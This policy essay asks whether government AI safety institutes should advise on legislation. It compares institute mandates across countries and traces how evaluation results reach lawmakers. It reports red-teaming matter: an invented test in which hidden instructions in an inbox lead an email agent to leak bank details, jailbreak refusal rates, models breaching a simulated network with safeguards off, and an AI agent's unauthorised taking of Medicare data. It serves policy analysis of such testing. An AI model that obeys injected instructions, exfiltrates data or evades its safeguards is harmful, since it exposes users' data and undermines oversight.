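# Should AI safety institutes advise on legislation, and how do they fit with existing law?

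## What is an AI safety institute, and what counts as advising on legislation?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United Kingdom founded the first one in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since set up something similar. Most of these bodies cannot make rules or punish anyone for breaking them, so if their staff find that a model is dangerous, someone else has to decide what to do about it.

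Australia gave its institute a slightly broader role. In November 2025, ministers announced in the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that it would evaluate AI capabilities, share information and "advise where updates to legislation might be needed". Few people would object to testers telling the government what they found, but advising that a law is out of date takes legal as well as technical knowledge, and Australia already had ministers, departments and regulators in charge of the laws in question. Whether a testing body should give such advice, and how its work fits with existing consumer, privacy and rights law, depends a good deal on what "advise" means.

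### From a British taskforce to a network of institutes

The UK institute began in April 2023 as a Foundation Model Taskforce with about £100 million. In September, the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce ("frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time). The government made it permanent in November, the month of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Ministers wanted the results to inform policy, but wrote that the institute was "not a regulator and will not determine government regulation", and that it would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

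The United States announced an institute in the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) described these three as a cluster of small, technical government bodies without regulatory powers. They thought lacking these powers was partly an advantage, because it kept the institutes out of some political fights and spared them the heavy procedure that comes with regulation. Their resources were very uneven, and the US institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff. The European Union's AI Office, which dates from the same period, evaluates models much as an institute does, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act.

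In 2025 two of the three changed their names and, to some extent, their focus. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February. In the UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers said it would concentrate on matters such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, added that the institute's work would not change. His statement is a bit hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which listed biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate.

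The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives it the job of making voluntary agreements with developers, helping industry write voluntary standards, and testing AI systems for national security risks. It also represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, so it does take a position on legislation, at least in other countries. Testing continued under the new name, and the cross-government testing taskforce that the institute had announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* was still adding members as of May 2026.

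Australia was late to set up an institute. Its institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, has its own technical specialists, and works with Australia's signals intelligence agency and national science agency. It became fully operational in early 2026, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a news summary on the website of an independent member of parliament. The institute also belongs to the international network of institutes, which has dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

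The Australian institute collaborates with frontier companies under memorandums of understanding. Such voluntary arrangements are fragile. The UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and its access stopped in September 2026 when the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

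### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. In an invented example, a company sells an AI agent (a model that takes actions as well as answering questions) to handle a small firm's email. A tester gives the agent a mock inbox containing a customer's bank details and a message with a hidden instruction to forward those details to an outside address. The tester then asks the agent to summarise the day's mail, and runs the test 100 times with small variations. The agent forwards the bank details in 12 of the runs.

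That rate is useful to know, but it covers only one kind of attack on one version of one product. It doesn't show how many criminals will try the attack, how many firms use the agent, or whether anybody has broken a law. Even if the agent had forwarded nothing in 100 independent runs, a true leak rate of up to about 3% would still be compatible with the result (at the usual 95% level, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is just under 0.05), and a cleverer attack might succeed every time. When the UK Government founded its institute, it said more generally that evaluations are not pass/fail tests and that their purpose is not to declare any system safe.

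Real evaluations also cover more alarming risks than those involving email. According to Araujo and colleagues, the British institute's early evaluations examined whether models could help with cyber-attacks, provide expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, or act on their own in ways that people would struggle to control. They also examined whether users could talk models out of their safeguards. Australia has contributed to joint international tests for leaks by agents, fraud and cyber threats.

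### Who tests, who advises, who drafts and who enforces

Four roles are easy to confuse. A tester measures what a model does. An adviser tells decision-makers what the measurements mean for their decisions. A policy department is responsible for a particular law and prepares changes to it for a minister. A regulator enforces the law, for instance by investigating and fining companies.

Australia's institute is plainly a tester. *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) quotes Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, calling it "a national testing capability". The 2025 announcement makes it an adviser too. In that announcement, the Australian Government also promised that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounds closer to a regulator's role. But it mentioned no power to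 investigate or fine, so it probably meant technical help for the regulators who do have those powers.

In Australia, several departments share the policy role. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* (July 2026) carried the names of the attorney-general, the ministers for communications, employment and industry, and two assistant ministers. Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities* reported that Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister for competition, would lead an examination of consumer law, while the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, would develop a framework for automated decisions inside government agencies. The institute is in the industry department, so if its staff conclude that consumer law has a gap, they are commenting on another minister's law. For AI-specific rules, Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and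 policy* (2026) describes a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department, whose job is to coordinate the design of national AI standards.

Australia already has regulators for its older laws, such as the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission for consumer law and the Information Commissioner for privacy. On 10 November 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a new one for AI safety. It would enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, though the financial penalties are still to be settled, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to report security incidents and let outsiders evaluate their models, as Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) also reported. Mandatory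 evaluation would be a large change for Australia, whose AI safety institute has so far worked with the companies by agreement.

None of the four passes a law. For an ordinary government bill in Australia, a department works out the policy, ministers approve it, and specialist lawyers in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel write the text on the department's instructions. The House of Representatives and the Senate then pass, amend or reject the bill, and the governor-general signs what they pass. The Office of AI does the drafting for the AI standards, and the government expects to bring legislation to parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. An institute has no vote at any stage and can only give useful information to the people who do have a say.

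### The layers of rules

Legislation is also only the top level of the rules that companies follow. Much of what a company has to do, or feels it ought to do, comes from the levels below.

| Layer | Who makes it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament | Yes, and only parliament can change it |
| Delegated legislation | A minister or agency, under powers that a statute grants | Yes, though parliament can usually strike it down |
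| Technical standard | Usually a standards body, with experts from industry and government | Only if a law or a contract makes it compulsory |
| Guidance | Departments, regulators and centres of expertise | No, though it may influence what a court or regulator regards as reasonable care |

In the email agent example, a statute would normally set out whether the firm that uses the agent or the company that built it must protect the customer's data, because that rule creates a duty. A rule that agents must resist a particular set of attacks before sale will quickly become outdated, so it fits better in delegated legislation or a technical standard. Advice to small firms to keep bank details out of the agent's inbox is guidance. A test result can be a reason to change any of these, and an institute that has no say on legislation may still have considerable influence on standards and guidance.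 In Australia, the National AI Centre, which advises businesses on adopting AI, already turns the institute's findings into practical guidance.

In Australia, an AI "standard" can mean either voluntary guidance or proposed law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's plan for AI* explains that the National AI Centre developed the Voluntary AI Safety Standard further into its Guidance for AI Adoption. Neither is binding, whereas the "AI standards" that Albanese announced in 2026 would be law, with penalties.

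### Technology-neutral law, and where the harm arises

Most of the law that applies to AI in Australia doesn't mention AI. It is technology-neutral, meaning that it governs conduct or harm whatever technology is involved. The standard example is the ban on misleading conduct in trade. A false claim about a refund breaks it whether the claim comes from a shop assistant, a brochure or a chatbot. In *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' section of the December 2025 National AI Plan, the government relied on "largely technology-neutral legal frameworks". The institute's page lists the main areas as privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and anti-discrimination.

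AI ethicist Rebecca Johnson said in the University of Sydney's *Australia’s National AI Plan released experts respond* (2025) that relying on these laws just as AI was moving from chatbots to agents was "like trying to regulate drones with road rules". The comparison seems unfair for chatbots, because the ban on misleading conduct works well on their false claims. It fits agents better, because laws that never mention technology can still rest on the assumption that a person acted, and offences such as hacking commonly depend on what that person knew and intended. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from a public website for Medicare statistics, and in November the Associated Press reported that it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

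Problems also differ in where they start. Upstream risks come from the model itself, which can, for example, help write an attack on a computer network no matter who is using it. Downstream harms come from a particular use, such as when a landlord's screening tool rejects applicants of one ethnic group or a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy. Charlton made roughly this distinction in July 2026, separating the everyday harms of AI's spreading use from frontier risks that could create new categories of harm. Weatherall replied that the harms "are already affecting Australians".

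Institutes have mostly looked upstream, at AI models, while consumer, privacy and discrimination law mostly operates downstream, on the business that deals with the customer, tenant or employee. This limits how much institutes can learn about existing law from an evaluation. For example, finding that a model tends to favour some names over others does not show that any landlord discriminated. Australia's institute is supposed to monitor real-world harms as well as model capabilities, while the British one has moved further upstream since 2025. Some problems belong to both sides. The leaking email agent is a weakness in a model and also a privacy breach at a small firm.

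### Four kinds of advice

Advice on law can mean at least four things, and the email agent can illustrate them all.

The most modest form of advice is reporting a technical fact, such as that an agent forwarded a customer's bank details in 12 out of 100 runs. Even this involves some judgement, because testers choose which experiments to run, but whether the figure is correct doesn't depend on the law.

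Pointing out a legal gap goes further. Suppose the privacy statute requires the firm that uses the agent to protect data, but puts no duty on the developer, the only party able to fix the weakness. To report this, an adviser has to read the statute, and probably the court decisions and the regulator's record as well. A lawyer might answer that contract law or product liability already covers the developer. Parliaments also sometimes leave a duty out on purpose, as when they exempt small businesses because complying would cost them too much, so calling an omission a "gap" can wrongly suggest an oversight.

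An adviser can then set out the options and their effects. The government might extend the duty to developers, require a test before sale, or leave the law unchanged and publish guidance. An institute could estimate with some authority how many leaks a pre-sale test would catch. It would know much less about what the test would cost a start-up or whether the privacy regulator has the staff to enforce a new duty, so it would need figures from others on both.

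Finally, an adviser can recommend one option, such as extending the duty to developers. This requires the adviser to weigh customers' safety against companies' costs and decide who should pay, which is the sort of choice ministers answer for in parliament. Such advice is fairly common in government. For example, the review that followed the Medicare breach recommended a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm, and Business Standard reported that Albanese would accept every recommendation.

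The boundaries are not always clear. A list of options that leaves out the obvious one is in effect a recommendation, and a test result can be presented under a headline that makes only one response look reasonable. The difference still matters, because the usual worry about technical staff straying into politics applies fully to a recommendation and hardly at all to a test result such as a leak rate. The Australian phrase, "advise where updates to legislation might be needed", fits pointing out gaps best, since an institute can identify where the problem is and leave the remedy to others. But a bold institute could read the phrase as permission to recommend new law, and a cautious one could decide that sending over its test results is enough.

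## Which governments have given their institute a say in legislation?

Of the eight governments compared here, Australia has gone furthest in giving its institute a written role in legislation. Its ministers asked the institute to advise where legislation might need updating, while the other seven governments mostly ask theirs to do research or inform policy. A week later, the Australian government published a softer version of the request.

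A mandate is the list of tasks that a government gives a body in writing. It is an incomplete guide to what the body does, because public servants routinely advise ministers without written instructions. A founding paper that never mentions legislation therefore neither forbids nor authorises staff to discuss it. A written task mainly protects staff from criticism for giving advice, since a tester who tells another department that its law is out of date can point to the line requesting that opinion.

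### Australia's four wordings

According to *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird, the government announced the institute on 25 November 2025 without any new binding obligations. The government listed advice on legislation alongside two other tasks, supporting good regulation and coordinating action across government. It did not say who would receive the advice, whether anyone had to respond to it, or whether the public would see it. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister, said the institute would help identify future risks and the government would respond with suitable protections.

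The National AI Plan followed on 2 December. In it, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that the institute's insights "will support ministers, portfolio agencies and regulators" in keeping laws and safety measures up to date. Portfolio agencies (the departments and agencies that answer to each minister) and regulators would remain responsible for harms in their own areas. The department called them "best placed" to judge how people use AI in their sectors and to "adjust regulatory approaches and the law if necessary".

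Supporting people who maintain laws is a smaller job than advising where laws need updating, because the institute can hand over technical material and let someone else judge whether a particular law has fallen behind. An institute that advises has to make that judgment itself. In the case of the email agent that leaks a customer's bank details, the institute could write to the Attorney-General's Department under the November wording that the privacy statute puts no duty on the developer. Under the December wording, a cautious official would send the leak rate and explain that only the developer can fix the weakness, without commenting on the statute.

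Under the plan, the institute would still "develop advice", on unspecified subjects, and would give existing regulators "independent advice" to help make sure that AI companies comply with Australian law. The explicit promise was now of advice on applying the law rather than changing it. Because the institute is a unit inside a department, "independent" presumably means independent of the companies, and perhaps of the regulators.

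The plan also introduced a rule that was not in the November release. Existing regulators would continue to identify and manage harms, and would "report any gaps in laws to the AISI" (the AI Safety Institute). This reverses the direction of the November promise, under which the institute was to notice when a law needed updating and tell the government.

There is a good case for one body collecting such reports. Suppose the privacy regulator receives complaints about an agent that leaks data, the consumer regulator receives complaints that its seller called it secure, and the online safety regulator hears that criminals are using it to harass people. Each might find that its statute doesn't cover the developer, without knowing that the others had run into the same problem. A body that received all three reports could see the pattern. It could also test the agent to find out whether only the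 developer can fix it, which the regulators may not have the equipment or staff to do.

But the government did not explain whether the institute should check a reported gap, pass it to the department responsible for the law, publish it, or keep a list. Regulators already tell their own policy departments when a statute gives them trouble, so reporting to the institute as well could be useful or could just add a step. The reporting rule is also only part of a policy plan, so a regulator that never reports a gap breaks no law.

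Other bodies were also looking for legal gaps before the institute opened. The same plan lists a Treasury review of AI and consumer law, work by the Attorney-General's Department on copyright and privacy, a health department review of healthcare regulation, and a review of medical device software led by the Therapeutic Goods Administration, the regulator of medicines and medical devices. The departments responsible for the laws were already doing the legal analysis when the institute joined, which helps explain its supporting role in the December plan.

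The government reworded the institute's role on 1 April 2026, when it tabled its response to a Senate committee that had finished its inquiry into AI in November 2024. The role was now to "assist Ministers, agencies, and regulators to ensure Australia's laws keep pace" with AI (Australian Government, 2026). This is a bit closer to the original promise, because it makes updating the law the institute's stated purpose and not just one use of its insights. The government also wrote that the institute "will not be a regulator", which clears up the ambiguous line in the November release about making companies comply with the law. The industry department prepared the response in consultation with 21 other departments and agencies, from the Treasury to the electoral commission. That number gives some idea of how many bodies are responsible for the relevant laws and might object if a testing unit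 told them what to amend.

The institute's own "About us" page gives the most modest account of its role. There, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a body that "supports work across government" to make sure that Australian laws and agencies "continue to protect Australians from AI-enabled harms". Its research on frontier models is meant to provide evidence for future policy decisions, and its monitoring of real-world harms is meant to help regulators and policymakers understand AI's effects in practice. The page does not repeat the promise of advice on legislation or the rule that regulators report gaps, but it is not a legal instrument, so leaving them out does not cancel them.

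The main change across the four texts is who decides that a law needs attention. In November 2025 it was the institute, at least on a natural reading, and from December it was the departments and regulators, with the institute helping. The reason may be that a plan for the whole government has to satisfy every department responsible for a law, but that is a guess. The difference may just as well be loose drafting by people who regarded "advise" and "support" as the same thing.

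The institute's formal position did not change, and it still exists by ministerial decision rather than by statute. *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, an article in the information-management trade publication IDM, describes its role as advisory, without statutory powers. The government promised to publish safety research but not advice to ministers, and it placed no duty on ministers to reply to that advice. Outsiders may therefore have no way to find out whether the institute has ever told a department that its law is out of date.

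### Britain's institute informs, now from the centre of government

British ministers were more careful from the start. In the institute's 2023 founding paper, they ruled out giving it a role in determining regulation. They wanted its research to "inform UK and international policymaking" and to supply technical tools for regulation, such as methods for checking whether a system complies with the rules.

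The British government designed its institute to report and explain its findings and leave legislation to others. The institute was to work with the Central AI Risk Function, a policy team in what was then the science and technology department, to give government current information about frontier models so that the regulatory framework stayed fit for purpose. When the Frontier AI Taskforce became the institute, its policy work, such as finding new uses for AI in public services, stayed in the department. Likewise, the international scientific report on AI safety, whose secretariat the institute housed, would summarise research and "not make policy or regulatory recommendations".

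The legal basis for Britain's AI Security Institute was a policy paper that the technology secretary presented to parliament. Ministers have since talked of a statutory footing. According to its government web page, the institute's mission is now to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Its own website adds the task of informing policymakers in Britain and allied countries about emerging capabilities and risks. Neither statement mentions legislation. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), a catalogue entry, lists it under "advisory bodies, offices or processes". That label is fair as long as it isn't taken to mean that the institute advises on what the law should be.

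In July 2026, the prime minister broke up the science and technology department and divided its work among other departments. According to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and the cabinet, along with responsibility for AI strategy. Online safety went to the culture department, and science to the business department. A new AI Taskforce, in a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet, would drive the overall strategy.

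The move cuts both ways for advice on law. The institute is now much nearer to the person who can order other departments to act. It is also further from some of the officials who look after particular statutes. Before July, a tester with a worry about the online safety law could take it to colleagues in the same department, and now the worry has to cross from one department to another. (The institute's website had not caught up by the end of November, and still named the old department.)

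Personal appointments also link the institute to the centre of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was already the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced. An adviser with both jobs can quickly tell the strategists what the testers find, without any formal procedure, but this leaves less of a public record than a written recommendation would.

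In late November the institute did give advice in public. Its two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, the senior members of parliament who question the prime minister. One of the questioners, Byrne, transcribed both in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In one, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. In the other, they wrote that they believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns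 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

This is a forecast about the whole field, and it depends on judgement about how companies will behave as well as on measurements. It does not advise that a particular act of parliament needs amending, but Burnham treated it as a reason to change the government's position. He told the committee that his intervention had come partly from the institute, and also from AI companies and other leaders. He proposed four principles for international agreement: human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI as a force for good.

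He also gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards for discussion before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies, in Miami, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced. Lawmakers often borrow from existing standards, so if governments adopt the new ones, the institute will have influenced future rules without being asked to comment on legislation.

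The letter became public because Burnham asked the institute to publish it, and it appeared on the government's website that afternoon (AI Security Institute, 2026). A prime minister who disliked its conclusions might not have asked. The episode is therefore good evidence that the British institute has access to the top of government, but much weaker evidence that the public can expect to see its advice.

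### The United States looks abroad, and South Korea legislates

The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The commerce secretary gave the center its current form. Its clearest role in relation to law is its mandate to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

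Australian ministers asked an open question about where laws might need updating, whereas the American centre has been told to resist burdensome foreign rules. It can still judge which rules are burdensome. Its staff may also advise on American bills, because federal agencies commonly give Congress technical comments on drafts when members ask for them. Lawmakers can also read the evaluations that the centre chooses to publish, including one in 2025 of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

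South Korea is the only country in this comparison that wrote its institute into an AI statute. The institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research body. Parliament then passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Article 12, as enacted, allows the science minister to operate an AI safety research institute. Its listed tasks include analysing risks, developing evaluation criteria and methods, cooperating with other countries, and researching safety policy, technology and standards.

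"Researching safety policy" is the listed task that comes closest to a say in legislation. The article doesn't list advising lawmakers, which is a different task, and finding a right to recommend new law there would read too much into the text. A researcher who studies how the act works in practice could still easily conclude that parliament should amend it. The minister has the power to enforce the act, including by fines.

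The statutory basis is also weaker than it sounds. Under the article, the minister "may" operate an institute, so a minister might be able to close it without asking parliament first. The act does provide a public list of tasks that a minister cannot change just by making an announcement. The Australian institute has no such list, and the government has described its role in four different ways within about a year.

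### Japan, Canada, India and Singapore

These four governments set up their institutes mainly to build technical knowledge, and gave the job of shaping AI law to other bodies.

In February 2024, Japan placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry. Several ministries help oversee its work, so a finding can reach the officials responsible for several laws at once. Its early publications were practical guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming them (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The AI Promotion Act of 2025 gave the main strategic role to a headquarters led by the prime minister.

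Canada's institute opened in November 2024 inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department. It works through the National Research Council and through CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academics. The same department had been responsible for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, Canada's main attempt at an AI law, which died when parliament's session ended in January 2025. A tester who finds a legal gap could therefore raise it with colleagues who prepared that bill. Such conversations may matter more than anything in the institute's mandate, but they are hard for outsiders to trace.

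India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners around a central hub, under the electronics and information technology ministry's IndiaAI Mission. In its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, the government proposed a separate AI Governance Group to coordinate policy, with an expert committee to advise it, while the institute would provide technical expertise on safety. On paper, India therefore separates testing from policy advice more than Australia does, although the same experts could contribute to both.

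In May 2024, Singapore's government made an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. The centre does research and testing, while the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, develops the country's frameworks for AI governance. University researchers are usually free to publish opinions about the law, but they do so as academics, and the government has no particular obligation to treat those opinions as official advice.

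The table compares these arrangements. Its entries for Japan, Canada, India and Singapore follow those governments' own descriptions from 2024 and 2025.

| Institute | Legal basis | Where it sits | Closest that its written role comes to legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Ministerial decision | Industry department | Advise where updates might be needed (2025); assist others so that laws keep pace (2026) |
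| United Kingdom | Ministerial decision | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Inform policymaking |
| United States | Commerce secretary's decision | Standards agency in the Commerce Department | Oppose burdensome foreign regulation |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | Government-funded research institute | Research safety policy |
| Japan | Government decision | Public technology agency | Develop evaluation methods and guides |
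| Canada | Government decision | Federal industry department | Research AI risks |
| India | Government decision | Network under the technology ministry | Supply technical expertise to policy bodies |
| Singapore | Government designation | University research centre | Research to support governance |

None of these countries has given its institute both a statutory basis and a written role in legislation. South Korea's institute has a statutory basis, but its assigned task is research. Australia asked its institute for advice on legislation without establishing it in statute. More commonly, an institute has neither, and its influence depends on who reads its work. Britain's institute has no written role in legislation, but in November 2026 the prime minister read a letter from the institute aloud to a parliamentary committee.

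## How can a test result lead to a change in the law?

It normally takes seven steps to get from a test to a change in the law. Testers run an experiment and turn it into a finding. Someone then has to show that the problem is hurting people outside the laboratory, or soon will, and lawyers check whether existing law already deals with it. If it doesn't, a minister chooses a remedy, drafters write it as a bill and parliament votes on it. Different people are in charge at different steps, and a finding can get stuck at any of them.

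### The test and the finding

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a result that looks like a strong case for new law. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The network imitates a firm doing sensitive commercial research, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review its design, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

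Twelve successes out of 12 is a fairly firm result. If the runs were independent, a true success rate below about 78% would produce it less than about 5% of the time (0.78 to the power of 12 is roughly 0.05). The attacks were also cheap. Zorz reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The conditions favoured the attacker, though. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to notice and respond to an intruder. One standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended.

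The effect of other differences from real life is harder to judge. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real employees and none of the old equipment that most companies still have. Some of these missing features would have made an attacker's job easier. The institute also noted that a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results.

At this stage the testers need access to the model, and for a test like this they need it without safeguards. In practice, that requires the company's cooperation. The finding can be wrong if the test is poor, and it can mislead a minister who isn't told the test conditions. The institute spent much of its technical report on caveats. In Constantin's headline, the model wins "in five hours", which is about a third of the median time, and a one-page briefing could easily also omit the words "with safeguards off".

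### What a lawmaker may conclude

A lawmaker can safely conclude that a current commercial model, with its cyber safeguards off, can carry out a whole attack on a small, fairly well protected network that nobody is monitoring. There is also good evidence of how quickly models are improving. In April 2026 a model completed the institute's earlier and much weaker network for the first time, and by December two models had completed the harder one. The set-up mistake doesn't by itself explain why the new models did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably had the same advantage, but without the mistake the new models might have failed too.

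Another tester's results also offer some support. Irregular, a company that measures models' hacking abilities, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none at the top level.

Neither result shows how often Astra would break into a company with a competent security team, or how easily a customer could get the public version to try. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns in its abstract that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. A lawmaker who wants to know about the public version needs tests of the safeguards.

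OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI watches high-risk accounts more closely, so the true figure could be quite different. OpenAI was also testing its own product, so an institute could usefully repeat the test.

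### From capability to harm

Testers can rarely show that a weakness is hurting anyone. A government needs that evidence from bodies that see incidents, such as the police, regulators and cyber agencies, and those bodies need a description of the weakness precise enough to recognise it in real cases. The evidence often arrives late, and victims may not know that an attacker used AI.

Britain's evidence on cyber-attacks changed within a month. On 3 November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the large number of software flaws that AI was helping to uncover (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said it had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber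 agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were largely combining adapted security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new.

These crimes do real harm, but they pose a rather different problem from the one in the institute's test. Zero Energy showed a frontier model working out new ways into a hardened network. The criminals were mostly exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, some of them with models that anyone can download. A lawmaker who treats the two as the same problem could respond to these crimes with a law on releasing frontier models, which might do little to stop them.

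Governments can't always wait for harm before changing the law. When the risk is that a model could help someone carry out a biological attack, for example, lawmakers have to rely on forecasts, and the case for legislating depends more on the test result and its caveats.

### Checking the law first

If the harm is serious enough to act on, the policy departments and regulators in charge of the relevant laws are responsible for the next step. They can do a gap analysis, a systematic check of which harms existing laws already cover. For this, they need to know from the earlier steps who did what and who could have stopped it.

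The Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the Australian government on economic policy, sets out three steps for reviewers in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). They first look at how people use AI, or soon will, and whether that use increases the risk of serious harm compared with a world without AI. They then identify who can influence the risk. Finally, they check whether an existing rule covers the risk, whether better enforcement or guidance would be enough, and if not, how to amend the rule.

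Criminals were breaking into company networks long before language models existed, so the harm from AI should be judged by how many extra break-ins it causes, or how much worse it makes them. This comparison is easy to forget. The institute did not measure how much its models would help a human attacker.

A rough version for an AI-run break-in, under British law, might look like this.

| Who could prevent it | What existing law does | What it may miss |
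|---|---|---|
| The attacker | The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime | Attackers abroad, though that is mainly a problem of enforcement |
| The company under attack | Data protection law requires "appropriate" security for personal data, and other regulations cover essential services | A firm with valuable commercial secrets but little personal data and no essential service |
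| The model's developer | The Computer Misuse Act can reach someone who supplies a tool believing that others will probably use it for hacking | A developer whose safeguards are weak but who has no such belief |

The law seems most likely to have a gap in how it covers the developer, though a victim might be able to sue for negligence. Parliament may have left out the ordinary firm on purpose. A department can use a table like this to decide where to look, but the department still has to do the legal work.

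That work is hard when there are few court rulings to rely on. In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, legal scholars at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, argued that the government had identified difficulties in applying existing law to AI years earlier and that these difficulties remained. They also pointed to stalled reviews and almost no test cases. A reviewer can therefore conclude that a law covers AI even though nobody has ever successfully used it that way.

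The commission suggested using a 2025 review by the Therapeutic Goods Administration, the medicines regulator, as a template. The regulator examined mainly one statute, consulted the public, and found the framework "largely appropriate" for AI. Because the review was narrow, readers could link each finding to the rule that needed attention. But many findings were that something needed further review, and the commission suggested that future reviews specify which harm a change would address and who should do the remaining work.

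### The case for doing it before new AI law

The commission wants Australia to finish its gap analyses before considering any economy-wide AI law. It mainly criticised a September 2024 government proposal for mandatory "guardrails", which would have required testing, risk management and transparency in high-risk uses of AI. The commission thought the government had proposed these without working out what existing rules already did. Medical devices, for example, already faced similar requirements, so the guardrails could have added paperwork without making patients safer. The commission also objected that the proposal would have treated every general-purpose model above some technical threshold as high-risk, whatever people used it for.

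AI-specific rules would then be a last resort, for harms that neither existing law nor new technology-neutral law can handle. The commission accepts that such cases exist. For instance, Australia sets design rules for cars because laws about careless driving wouldn't protect people from faulty brakes.

The commission relied heavily on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to show that badly designed rules are expensive. It cited research finding that the GDPR halved the number of new apps entering the market, but noted that most of the evidence covers only the short term. The example is slightly awkward because the GDPR is itself technology-neutral. It supports caution about any broad and burdensome law, but is weaker evidence that AI-specific law is worse than the alternative.

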